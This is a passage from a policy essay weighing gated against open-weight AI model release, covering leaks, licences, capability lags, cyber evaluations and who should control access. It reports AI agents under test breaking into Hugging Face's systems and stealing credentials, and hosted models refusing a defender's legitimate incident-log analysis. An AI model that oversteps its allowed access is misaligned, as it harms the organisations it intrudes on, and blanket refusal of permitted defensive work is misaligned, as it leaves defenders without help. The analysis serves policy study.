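After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent GitHub takedown notices under US copyright law, and GitHub removed a program that downloaded the files. Such notices work on sites that have an address and a legal department, but not on BitTorrent users or on copies that people already have. They also depend on Meta holding a copyright in the weights. Without one, Meta would have to rely on its contract with the approved researchers and find out which of them had leaked the files. It never publicly named anyone.

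The licence did influence companies that wanted to stay within the law. In April 2023 the American company Together and several partners launched RedPajama, a project to recreate LLaMA's training data so that people could build a similar model without Meta's restrictions. They probably would not have launched it if businesses had felt free to use the leaked weights.

A developer can most easily enforce a licence against businesses that have to be visible to make money. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) describes the licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A business that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it may use K3 commercially. On the day Moonshot published the weights, OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, already listed seven providers of K3.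 Moonshot can use that list to contact any provider that needs an agreement, but it has no such list of people running K3 in private.

A licence can therefore protect a developer's income after release much better than it can prevent misuse. If the licence restricted the weights to an approved group, the model would also lose the open source label, as in the hospital example.

### Marginal risk and the value of a gate

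A gate may achieve nothing even if the weights never leak, because it can prevent only the marginal risk, which is the harm a release enables beyond what people could already do.

Suppose that 1,000 people want to break into a hospital's computers. Ten of them could do it with the tools they can already get, and fourteen could with a new model. A gate that held perfectly would stop the additional four until someone else published an equally capable model. After that, all fourteen could attack whether or not the gate held. If the gate had an even chance of leaking immediately, it would stop two attackers on average until the equal model appeared.

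*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to estimate marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. The analyst names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst also gives evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. The paper found that most existing studies of misuse left out several of these steps, so nobody could say with much confidence how large the marginal risk was.

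In hindsight, the LLaMA leak seems to have added little risk. LLaMA was better for its size than any model people could then download, and Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests. But GPT-3 was nearly three years old, OpenAI sold access to stronger models, and anyone could already download BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. People used LLaMA for some unpleasant chatbots and a great deal of research. No disaster is publicly known to have followed from the leak, which is consistent with a small marginal risk but doesn't show that the next leak would be as harmless.

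A gate matters most for the first model to reach a dangerous ability. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's worry about a baseline that creeps upwards also applies here, because each developer that publishes an equal model makes the others' gates less useful. For a gate to last, every developer that can build such a model has to keep it closed.

### How far behind the open models are

How long open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed models limits what a single developer's gate can achieve. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimated this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and counted the days back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

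The word "significantly" matters because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5, so by score alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But their plausible ranges overlap, at about 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the runs. The average gap was four months by that test, and six months when they required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

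Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. The leading companies also don't release all their best models. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, averaged three months.

For gates, the gap between open and closed models in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ability. In July 2026 AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need a decade of security experience. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The gap of four to seven months that the Manhattan Institute team cited comes from these tests.

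In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Lee and Barry used Epoch's benchmark-combining method on hacking alone and looked at the newer GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, January to May 2026 | The best one on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
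| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Combined cyber score | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber estimates come from different tests and different models, so the last row doesn't mean the gap has widened again. AISI trusts its network results less than its short-task results, because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which could make them look slightly weaker than they are. Still, the estimates fall in a narrow range. If the pattern of early 2026 continues, a company that keeps a leading model closed can expect open-weight models to match it in roughly four to seven months.

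### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two releases in the summer of 2026 tested whether a gate can hold once others have the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its cyber capabilities were well behind those of the leading closed models and ahead of GLM-5.2's.

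One test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the result applies more to small, badly protected companies than to banks. In another test, which involved attacking the software inside the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so in about half the tasks. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks in either test.

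On 27 July, as promised, Moonshot published K3's 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.56 terabytes. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, calls the licence a modified MIT licence, but Willison points out that Moonshot no longer describes it that way and that the new terms go further. K3's debut unsettled Silicon Valley because it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. It also prompted the industry letter in defence of open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese developers.

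After 27 July, a gate on any model no better than K3 could do little to restrict abilities that K3 also had. If an American company vetted every applicant for such a model, those it rejected would mostly turn to Moonshot's model instead.

GLM-5.3 followed in August, about four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. In Anthropic's own test of the Chrome attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

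The parity may not extend beyond that benchmark. Lee and Barry found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind across several tests, which would put it level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular ran it through 13 realistic attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. But when Irregular had it look for flaws planted in open source code, remembering the original code had helped in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that reviewers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised a program can spot a planted change without being able to find a new flaw. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the memorisation casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the size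 of the gap.

### Time for defenders

A gate on a leading model can still give the people who protect computer systems a few months with it before attackers have anything comparable. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period for preparation. Anthropic says that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the best evidence that a gate has helped, but the figure comes from the company that ran the programme, and it counts flaws found, which is easier than repairing them. We also don't know how many the same organisations would have found with the weaker models that everyone had.

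Finding a flaw early helps only if users get the fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Software makers often publish corrected code some time before they send out the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave Firefox fixes at this stage to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. It turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use a gated model to find thousands of flaws will publish thousands of fixes, and each fix may help an attacker with an open model until users install it. The months of gated access help software makers more if they also shorten this delay.

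The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes two opposing views on who gains from open models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders. A large software company can fix a flaw once for all its customers, while a hospital has to find time to install the fix.

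Six months after Mythos Preview, defenders were still far from finished. So many critical vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026 that people began to call it "Black October". This prompted Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, to write *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought the strain on security teams looked like the system working, since more people were fixing vulnerabilities, but he expected the number of vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

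A gate of a few weeks achieves much less. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is enough time to run tests and perhaps to warn a few software makers, but hardly enough for hospitals to install the fixes.

### Casual misuse

A gate could plausibly also discourage people who would misuse a model on a whim but won't fill in a form, invent an employer or risk a ban, but the evidence for this is poor. Anthropic's bans show that a provider can catch some misuse, but not how many people were put off trying, or how many moved to an open-weight model afterwards. Nobody seems to have compared misuse of similar models with and without a gate.

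The available evidence suggests that a gate's effect depends on what else people can download. CBS News quotes Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard tests AI systems for weaknesses, as saying that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. Someone who is asked to fill in a form on one page can download one of these versions from another page. Price is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

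Hardware requirements help restrict who can run the largest models. K3's weights would fill twenty Nvidia H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, and those chips would cost about $500,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues used. Most people who want K3 will therefore go through a hosting company, which can refuse requests and close accounts, though its rules may be looser than Moonshot's or Anthropic's. This protection also fades with time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on consumer hardware match the best models from a year earlier or less. A determined criminal can avoid the wait by renting the chips.

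### A record of who received the weights

A developer's list of approved recipients is of little use for tracing a leak if everyone gets an identical file, which is one reason Meta's list of approved researchers didn't lead to a publicly named culprit. The list is more useful if each copy has its own mark. Mensch said Mistral had watermarked the copy that became "miqu", and he could say it came from an employee of an early customer. This is a single case, and Mistral took it lightly. Later fine-tuning may also remove a mark.

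Still, recipients who know their copy can identify them have a reason to protect it, particularly if they want the next version. The list of recipients also lets a developer warn them when it finds a fault in the model, which it could not do with anonymous downloaders. Recipients can then install a corrected version or stop using the model in a hospital, for example.

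## Which benefits of openness survive restricted access

People excluded by an effective access restriction miss whatever benefits open release would have given them. CIPPIC's *Bolstering Open-Source AI in the Era of Closed, Big Tech Models*, a post on the website of a Canadian public-interest law clinic, lists benefits including inspection for errors and bias, lower costs, customisation and control over one's own data. Other supporters of open models add reproducible research and independence from a supplier.

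Each benefit depends on particular parts of a model and particular freedoms, so a restriction can remove one benefit and leave another intact. For gated downloads, the table assumes an arrangement like the university's, where approved people get the weights but may not pass them on. For open weights, it assumes a licence that allows any use.

| Benefit | What people need for it | Hosted access | Gated download | Open weights |
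| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside scrutiny | Answers, for testing; weights, to look inside; training data, to find causes | Testing, as far as the provider allows | Testing and looking inside, for approved people | Testing and looking inside, for anyone |
| Reproducible results | A copy that doesn't change, and the freedom to share it | Only while the provider keeps that version | Among approved people | Yes |
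| Privacy | Weights, code to run them and a suitable computer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence from a supplier | A copy nobody can withdraw, and the freedom to modify and share it | No | For the version people already have | Yes |
| Low prices through competing hosts | The freedom to sell access | No, though rival models compete | No | Yes |
| Adaptation to small languages and niche uses | Weights, and the freedom to modify them and share the result | Partly, through hosted fine-tuning | Yes, but recipients can't share the result | Yes |

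### Outside scrutiny and safety research

Researchers can learn a lot about a model by asking it questions. To find out whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than it gives men, they can send thousands of paired questions through an API and compare the answers. They can do this without the weights, but only if the provider tolerates it.

For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a Mozilla-supported report, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) compared the researcher access policies of six developers of closed models (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection) and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. Four of the six offered researchers cheaper API access. Applicants had to describe themselves and their project, then wait about four weeks for a decision from Anthropic or four to six from OpenAI. Because the developers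 chose whom to admit, they could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

A researcher testing a model's safeguards also looks much like somebody trying to get round them. All six developers banned output that safety tests often try to provoke. Harrington and Vermeulen cite an earlier study that found four of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had suspended accounts of people doing public interest research. People who tested whether Midjourney's image generator would copy protected works lost several paid accounts without a refund. Suspensions seemed fairly rare, and some of these policies will have changed since 2024. But few of the developers offered an adequate appeal, and a researcher who fears losing her account may decide not to run the tests.

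More recent work suggests that API access is still awkward for outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists practical obstacles, including very low request limits and faults that appear only after hours of testing, but doesn't measure how often they occur. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies evaluators' access by what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how much time they get. It bases these levels on what companies have disclosed publicly, which is inconsistent and may not match the access evaluators actually receive. So when a company announces that outsiders have tested its model, readers often can't tell how thorough the test was.

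A provider could remove most of these limits on outside research without releasing its weights. In 2023, four developers supplied models for a public testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference, through APIs that allowed many requests and didn't ban people for improper prompts. A provider can also let evaluators fine-tune a model or use a version without safeguards. The right of access that Hacker proposes for vetted researchers would stop the provider from choosing who gets access.

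Research on a model's internals usually requires the weights, and a gated download is enough for that. Tracing a bias to its source also requires the training data, which most open-weight developers withhold. Harrington and Vermeulen found that the leading closed developers also withheld theirs, for legal, reputational and competitive reasons.

Open weights also do little to help researchers scrutinize closed models. A researcher who studies GLM-5.3's weights may learn something general about language models, but can't assume that Claude has the same flaws. Hibbard's many pairs of eyes need access to the models people use, and if those are closed, only better hosted access provides it.

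### Reproducing a result

If a provider allows five requests a minute, a researcher who wants twenty answers to each of 10,000 questions needs almost 28 days to make the 200,000 requests. If the provider updates the model during that time, her answers come from two different models, and she may not know it. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions updates that invalidate results in this way, and also providers that switch without notice to a compressed or weaker model when their servers are busy.

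When a researcher studies a model without access to its weights, someone who later repeats the study and gets a different result can't tell whether the researcher made a mistake or the provider changed the model. If both have the weights, they can check that they are using the same file. They also need the same questions and settings, but the researcher can publish those herself.

A provider can make research on a hosted model easier to reproduce by naming each version clearly and keeping old ones available, as Harrington and Vermeulen recommend. Those versions stay available only as long as the provider is willing to pay for servers to run models few customers want. A gated download gives approved researchers a permanent copy, but a sceptic whom the developer turns away cannot use the model to check their work.

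Researchers who use an open-weight model through a hosting company have the same difficulty as anyone else, because the host may compress the model too. But if the results look odd, they can run the original themselves or try another host.

### Privacy

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't send patient records to anybody. It needs the weights, the code to run them and permission to use them, but not the training data or the right to pass the model on. A gated download therefore keeps those records as private as an open one.

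Hosted access can't keep a hospital's patient records in-house, because the provider has to receive the question in order to answer it. The provider may also store it. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable, its most capable model for the general public, so that it can investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. It admits that this puts it at some disadvantage with customers. Privacy, a benefit of open release, conflicts directly here with the ability to investigate misuse, a benefit of closed release, because the same records could expose both patients and attackers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the stored data in cloud storage they control, which helps, but the records still have to leave the hospital for the model to read them.

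Having a model's weights isn't always enough for privacy and control. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish running a model on one's own hardware from running it on rented machines and from paying another company to run it. On rented machines, the model's developer sees nothing, but the cloud company still controls the hardware. A customer who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company shows that company all her prompts and outputs, as a Claude user does with Anthropic, though she can choose a host whose country and terms she trusts.

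### The evidence that hosted models refused

After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face needed to find out what OpenAI's agents had done inside its systems. The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted language models to read it, put the events in order, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with leading models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) names Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, and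 says it finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems.

Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reported the switch to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face has an interest in the story, since its business is sharing open models. But OpenAI (2026), which was testing the agents when they broke in, partly confirms it. OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face was already using open-source models to reconstruct events when the two companies made contact.

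Hugging Face needed only the weights, the code to run them and a licence that allowed the work. It could have used a gated model just as well, provided it already had the files. It recommends that other defenders choose a capable model and have it ready before an attack. It also says that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. That seems right, because an attacker could use the same log as working instructions.

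The companies may not have been entirely free to be more lenient. The newsletter Platformer reports that the Trump administration made them limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. It also describes the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched with more than 40 organisations after the breach, as mostly a lobbying effort for open models.

*Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, suggests a way to keep the safeguards and still help defenders. Under this proposal, Hugging Face would have sent proof that the log came from its own systems and that its security team was analysing it, and the provider could then have made a narrow exception. OpenMined is still testing the technology, which would also have to handle intruders who steal the means of proving identity. This is plausible, since the agents had just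 stolen credentials.

### Independence from a supplier

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 has the same underlying abilities as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. To comply, Anthropic switched off both hosted models for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

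The government feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow method, which found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed, and Fable became available worldwide again (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

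Vetting did not protect organisations from the order. Gadget Review's *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That ‘Helps Attackers More Than Defenders’* reports that about 150 vetted organisations in 15 countries had been using Mythos, and that 76 security experts protested against the order. If those figures are right, organisations outside the United States waited longest, even though Anthropic had already vetted them. The order was also a problem for American businesses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they now need to check the nationality of staff who use AI.

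If these had been open-weight models, customers would have kept using their copies. That would have helped a hospital that was relying on them, but it would have been harmful if the government's fear was justified, since the ability to recall a dangerous model quickly is one of the main reasons to host it. The case shows how much customers depend on a provider and its government, but it is little evidence of whether this recall was wise.

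Customers can partly protect themselves by using several closed suppliers. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's models stayed available in June. OpenMined cites a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers in which 37 per cent used five or more models. Having several suppliers helps when one of them fails or changes its prices. It doesn't help if a government gives every company in the country the same order, and it helps less when rival models have similar safeguards, as Hugging Face found.

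People with a gated download can keep running the version they have, but they depend on the developer for the next one. If the developer loses interest, each hospital with the university's model can repair its own copy but can't publish the repair for others. To stay independent in the long term, users therefore need the freedom to share as well as the weights, as with the abandoned website plugin.

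Gomes argues that, for countries without their own computing power, cheap hosted models only replace dependence on hardware with dependence on a foreign platform.

### Prices

When anyone may host a model, companies compete to sell access to it and customers can switch between them easily. The hosts need the weights and the right to charge for access, and a gated download almost by definition rules out such hosting. Open-weight licenses can also limit this competition. Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 both require large hosts to reach an agreement with the developer first, and the developer may not accept terms that let them undercut its own service.

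In early 2025 Solaiman and colleagues compared four leading models, two with open weights and two closed, using information from the developers' own documents. They chose the highest-scoring models on a Stanford benchmark leaderboard, but used an older version of GPT-4 for comparability. The last column adds an illustrative monthly bill for a customer who uses a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens.

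| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Languages listed | Example monthly bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | $5 | $16 | 8 | $8,200 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Open | $0.27 | $1.10 | About 70 | $490 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | $10 | $30 | 27 | $16,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | $3 | $15 | 13 | $6,000 |

DeepSeek was by far the cheapest, but Llama cost more than Claude. Four models are too few to show how openness affects prices, and these prices are long out of date. But they show that open weights don't guarantee a low price, because a large model is expensive to run whoever runs it. Prices have also been falling in general. Gomes cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year,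 which explains only a small part of that drop. Competition from open models and smaller models that do the same work probably explain some of the rest, but the figures don't separate their effects.

Customers may have to choose between a low price and privacy or independence. Solaiman and colleagues put the chips for running DeepSeek v3 at $256,000 or more. Even with free electricity, the example customer would need about 43 years to recover that by saving $490 a month, or under four years by saving the $6,000 a month that Claude would cost. Running a large model oneself therefore saves money only for heavy users, and most others would pay more to keep their data in-house. Small models can avoid this expense because they run on computers many organisations already own.

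### Small languages and niche uses

The languages in the table depend on what each developer trained its model on, and openness made no consistent difference. The longest and shortest lists both belong to open-weight models. Welsh appears only under GPT-4, a closed model. The lists come from the developers and don't show how well a model writes any of the languages.

Openness affects what people can do when a model lacks their language. A Welsh publisher could fine-tune Llama on Welsh books. All four models allowed some fine-tuning, but the publisher couldn't have given a fine-tuned closed model to Welsh schools to run themselves, and would have lost it if the provider had retired the original model.

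Llama's weights would have solved those problems, but full fine-tuning of the 405-billion-weight version needs 3.25 terabytes of memory. That takes 41 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $1 million at the price Solaiman and colleagues use. Low-rank adaptation is far cheaper because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, though the result may be somewhat worse. The publisher could also start from a smaller model. Gomes points to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, which included small models with compressed versions and instructions for running them locally.

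With a gated download, the publisher could still fine-tune the model on Welsh text but could not share the result. It could perhaps publish the low-rank add-on, but that is useless without the original weights. Sharing matters more for small languages than for most uses, because few organisations have both Welsh text and someone who can fine-tune a model, and without sharing each of them would repeat the same work.

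Fine-tuning can't easily change how a model breaks text into tokens. Developers choose the method early, mostly with widely used languages in mind, so the same paragraph may take many more tokens in a less widely used language and cost more wherever the host charges by the token. Solaiman and colleagues note that this price gap has persisted even as models have improved. To remove it, a developer usually has to repeat much of the training, which takes data and computing power that neither open nor gated weights provide.

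### The reply from the other side

Defenders of hosted access can answer that most people never use a model's weights directly. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and hardly any of them could run such a model at home. They want an app that works. A provider can also monitor and repair the model, and it can be held responsible when something goes wrong, as even OpenMined, which does not defend central control, points out.

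On this view, the few people who need more can apply for it. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access to cyber abilities "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". According to *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI began widening its programme for defenders to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams in April 2026. The most trusted could use a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the breach and invited other defenders to apply.

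People who never download a model can still gain from those who do, because hosts can offer it at lower prices and specialists can find its flaws. People who can't program benefit from free software in the same way.

Vetting can serve many defenders well if they apply before they need access. At the time of the breach, Anthropic ran a free programme that let approved security professionals do work that its safeguards otherwise blocked, but the programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, not Fable. Under its current rules, Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. A company that applied on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended, might have waited until 22 July, six days after Hugging Face published its findings. An open model also takes preparation, but a company can start that without waiting for anyone's approval.

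### Whom vetting leaves out

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, shows who has trouble getting access even when the developer wants to admit many defenders. Its three tiers are Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

Individuals, including independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain open source software, can get only the lowest tier of access, and only on a paid plan. Large companies depend on some of that software. Organisations have to prove who they are and meet security standards that rise with the tier. By mid-December, even Defense users must adopt a login method that resists phishing and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use. Banks already take measures like these, but a small clinic may have nobody who knows how.

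Access also depends on location. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that a government could force the applicant to hand over access, and it reviews every new organisation for the top tier jointly with the US government. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against passing on dangerous abilities, but an honest defender in a country that raises these concerns can't do much to satisfy them.

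Small organisations often rely on an outside security company, but the programme covers only an approved company's own systems. A company that wants to use the model on a hospital's network has to apply separately for each service. Anthropic isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves, such as a scanner that a hospital could run without expert staff. As a result, hospitals without security experts may be the last to benefit.

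Confidentiality requirements exclude other organisations. The programme requires Anthropic to keep data so that it can detect misuse. An earlier version of the application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, ruled out organisations whose agreements with the company forbade it to keep data. The current rules make exceptions for some of them.

Research programmes also exclude some researchers. The US scheme that distributes donated API credits and computing power is open only to researchers based in the United States. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that the EU's legal definition of a research organisation can exclude groups that also campaign, which are often the ones studying AI's effects on society. A provider that selects researchers itself may also prefer not to admit its harshest critics.

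For now, a volunteer turned down by these programmes can still use GLM-5.3 to analyse malware. If China's planned limits or a new American rule stopped the release of such models, being turned down would matter much more.

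## Who would decide on access, and under what legal authority

Until the summer of 2026, the leading American developers decided for themselves who could use their most powerful models. Anthropic picked its partners for Mythos Preview in a programme called Project Glasswing, and it wrote the rules that leave out volunteers and small clinics. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak. In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies got new models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

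People who agree that some models need a gate may still distrust everybody who could run it.

### Four possible gatekeepers

| Gatekeeper | Incentive | Knowledge of the model | Accountability | Reach across borders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | To sell access and avoid a scandal | The best, since it trained and tested the model | To owners and customers | Worldwide, while it alone has the weights |
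| Hosting platform | To attract models and users | Often little beyond the published files | To owners and customers | Worldwide, but users can go to another site |
| Independent body | Depends on who pays it | Whatever the developer must show it | To whoever licenses it | Usually one country |
| Government | Security, but also trade and politics | Its own tests and secret intelligence | To courts and voters | Its own territory and companies |

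A developer earns money from the access it controls. The partners that Anthropic and OpenAI chose for their restricted models often included large business customers. These choices may well have been right, since such companies run software many people depend on, but outsiders had no way to check.

A platform such as Hugging Face can refuse to host a model, but people can still share small models without it, as they did with GPT-4chan. Companies that sell access to running models have more control over who uses the largest ones, because few users own the hardware to run a model like Kimi K3. Some customers also use these companies as a safeguard. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

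In June 2026, two members of the US House, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed a role for independent auditors. Under their draft Great American AI Act, a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains the most powerful models would have to publish a safety plan. Every six months it would have to hire licensed auditors to check that it was following the plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have full access to the company's records, staff and systems, and the government could fine the company up to $1 million a day for each violation.

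These auditors would know nearly as much as the developer, but they wouldn't decide who gets a model. They would check each company against its own plan, so a company with a lax plan could pass. Companies would also hire the auditors, who would then have a reason to go easy on them to keep their business. An auditor that a regulator chose and paid would be freer to report bad news.

Only a government can force a developer to obey. The same House draft would give CAISI, the American testing centre, a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years to evaluate models and do other work, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Senators negotiating a separate bill in September wanted to go further and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe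 models*.

But a government has interests besides safety. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Four months later the Commerce Department issued the order that took Fable and Mythos offline. There is no evidence that the dispute led to the order, but a developer that has quarrelled with its government would have reason to worry about asking it for a licence.

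It therefore makes sense to divide the work. The developer would provide the model and its test results, and an outside body that the developer doesn't pay would retest the model. A government would then decide on access under published criteria, and a court could review the decision. Only the developer can run the accounts from day to day, so it would still have to do that.

### Whether gates protect the companies already in front

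Critics suspect that any such system would mainly protect the leading companies. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems in the United States and give other countries the lead in open ones. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objects to the government favouring one kind of developer. It sees open models as some protection against government interference with people's access to information.

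If a rule took open-weight models away, many American customers would have to pay a closed provider much more. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by Republicans on two House committees, which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API as Chinese ones. In August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

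The accusation fits proposals to restrict Chinese models better than it fits the review system Washington has set up. That system covers only closed models, so it burdens Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not their open competitors. Not all closed developers want restrictions on access to open models. Google and OpenAI signed the industry letter in July, though they depend on selling closed models just as Anthropic does. Anthropic has proposed a regulator, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that would screen Anthropic's own advanced models as well as open ones before release.

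A rule can also help large companies and still be worth having. The approval process for medicines favours firms that can afford long trials, but few people would abolish it for that reason. Access restrictions are easier to defend if they cover only models that fail a test for a specific danger, treat open and closed developers alike, and aren't run by a competitor. Another way to limit the advantage to large companies is the Manhattan Institute's bargain, which would require companies that receive antitrust protection to publish weights that others could host. The institute expects competition among those hosts to push prices towards the cost of computing.

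### What Washington has done since 2024

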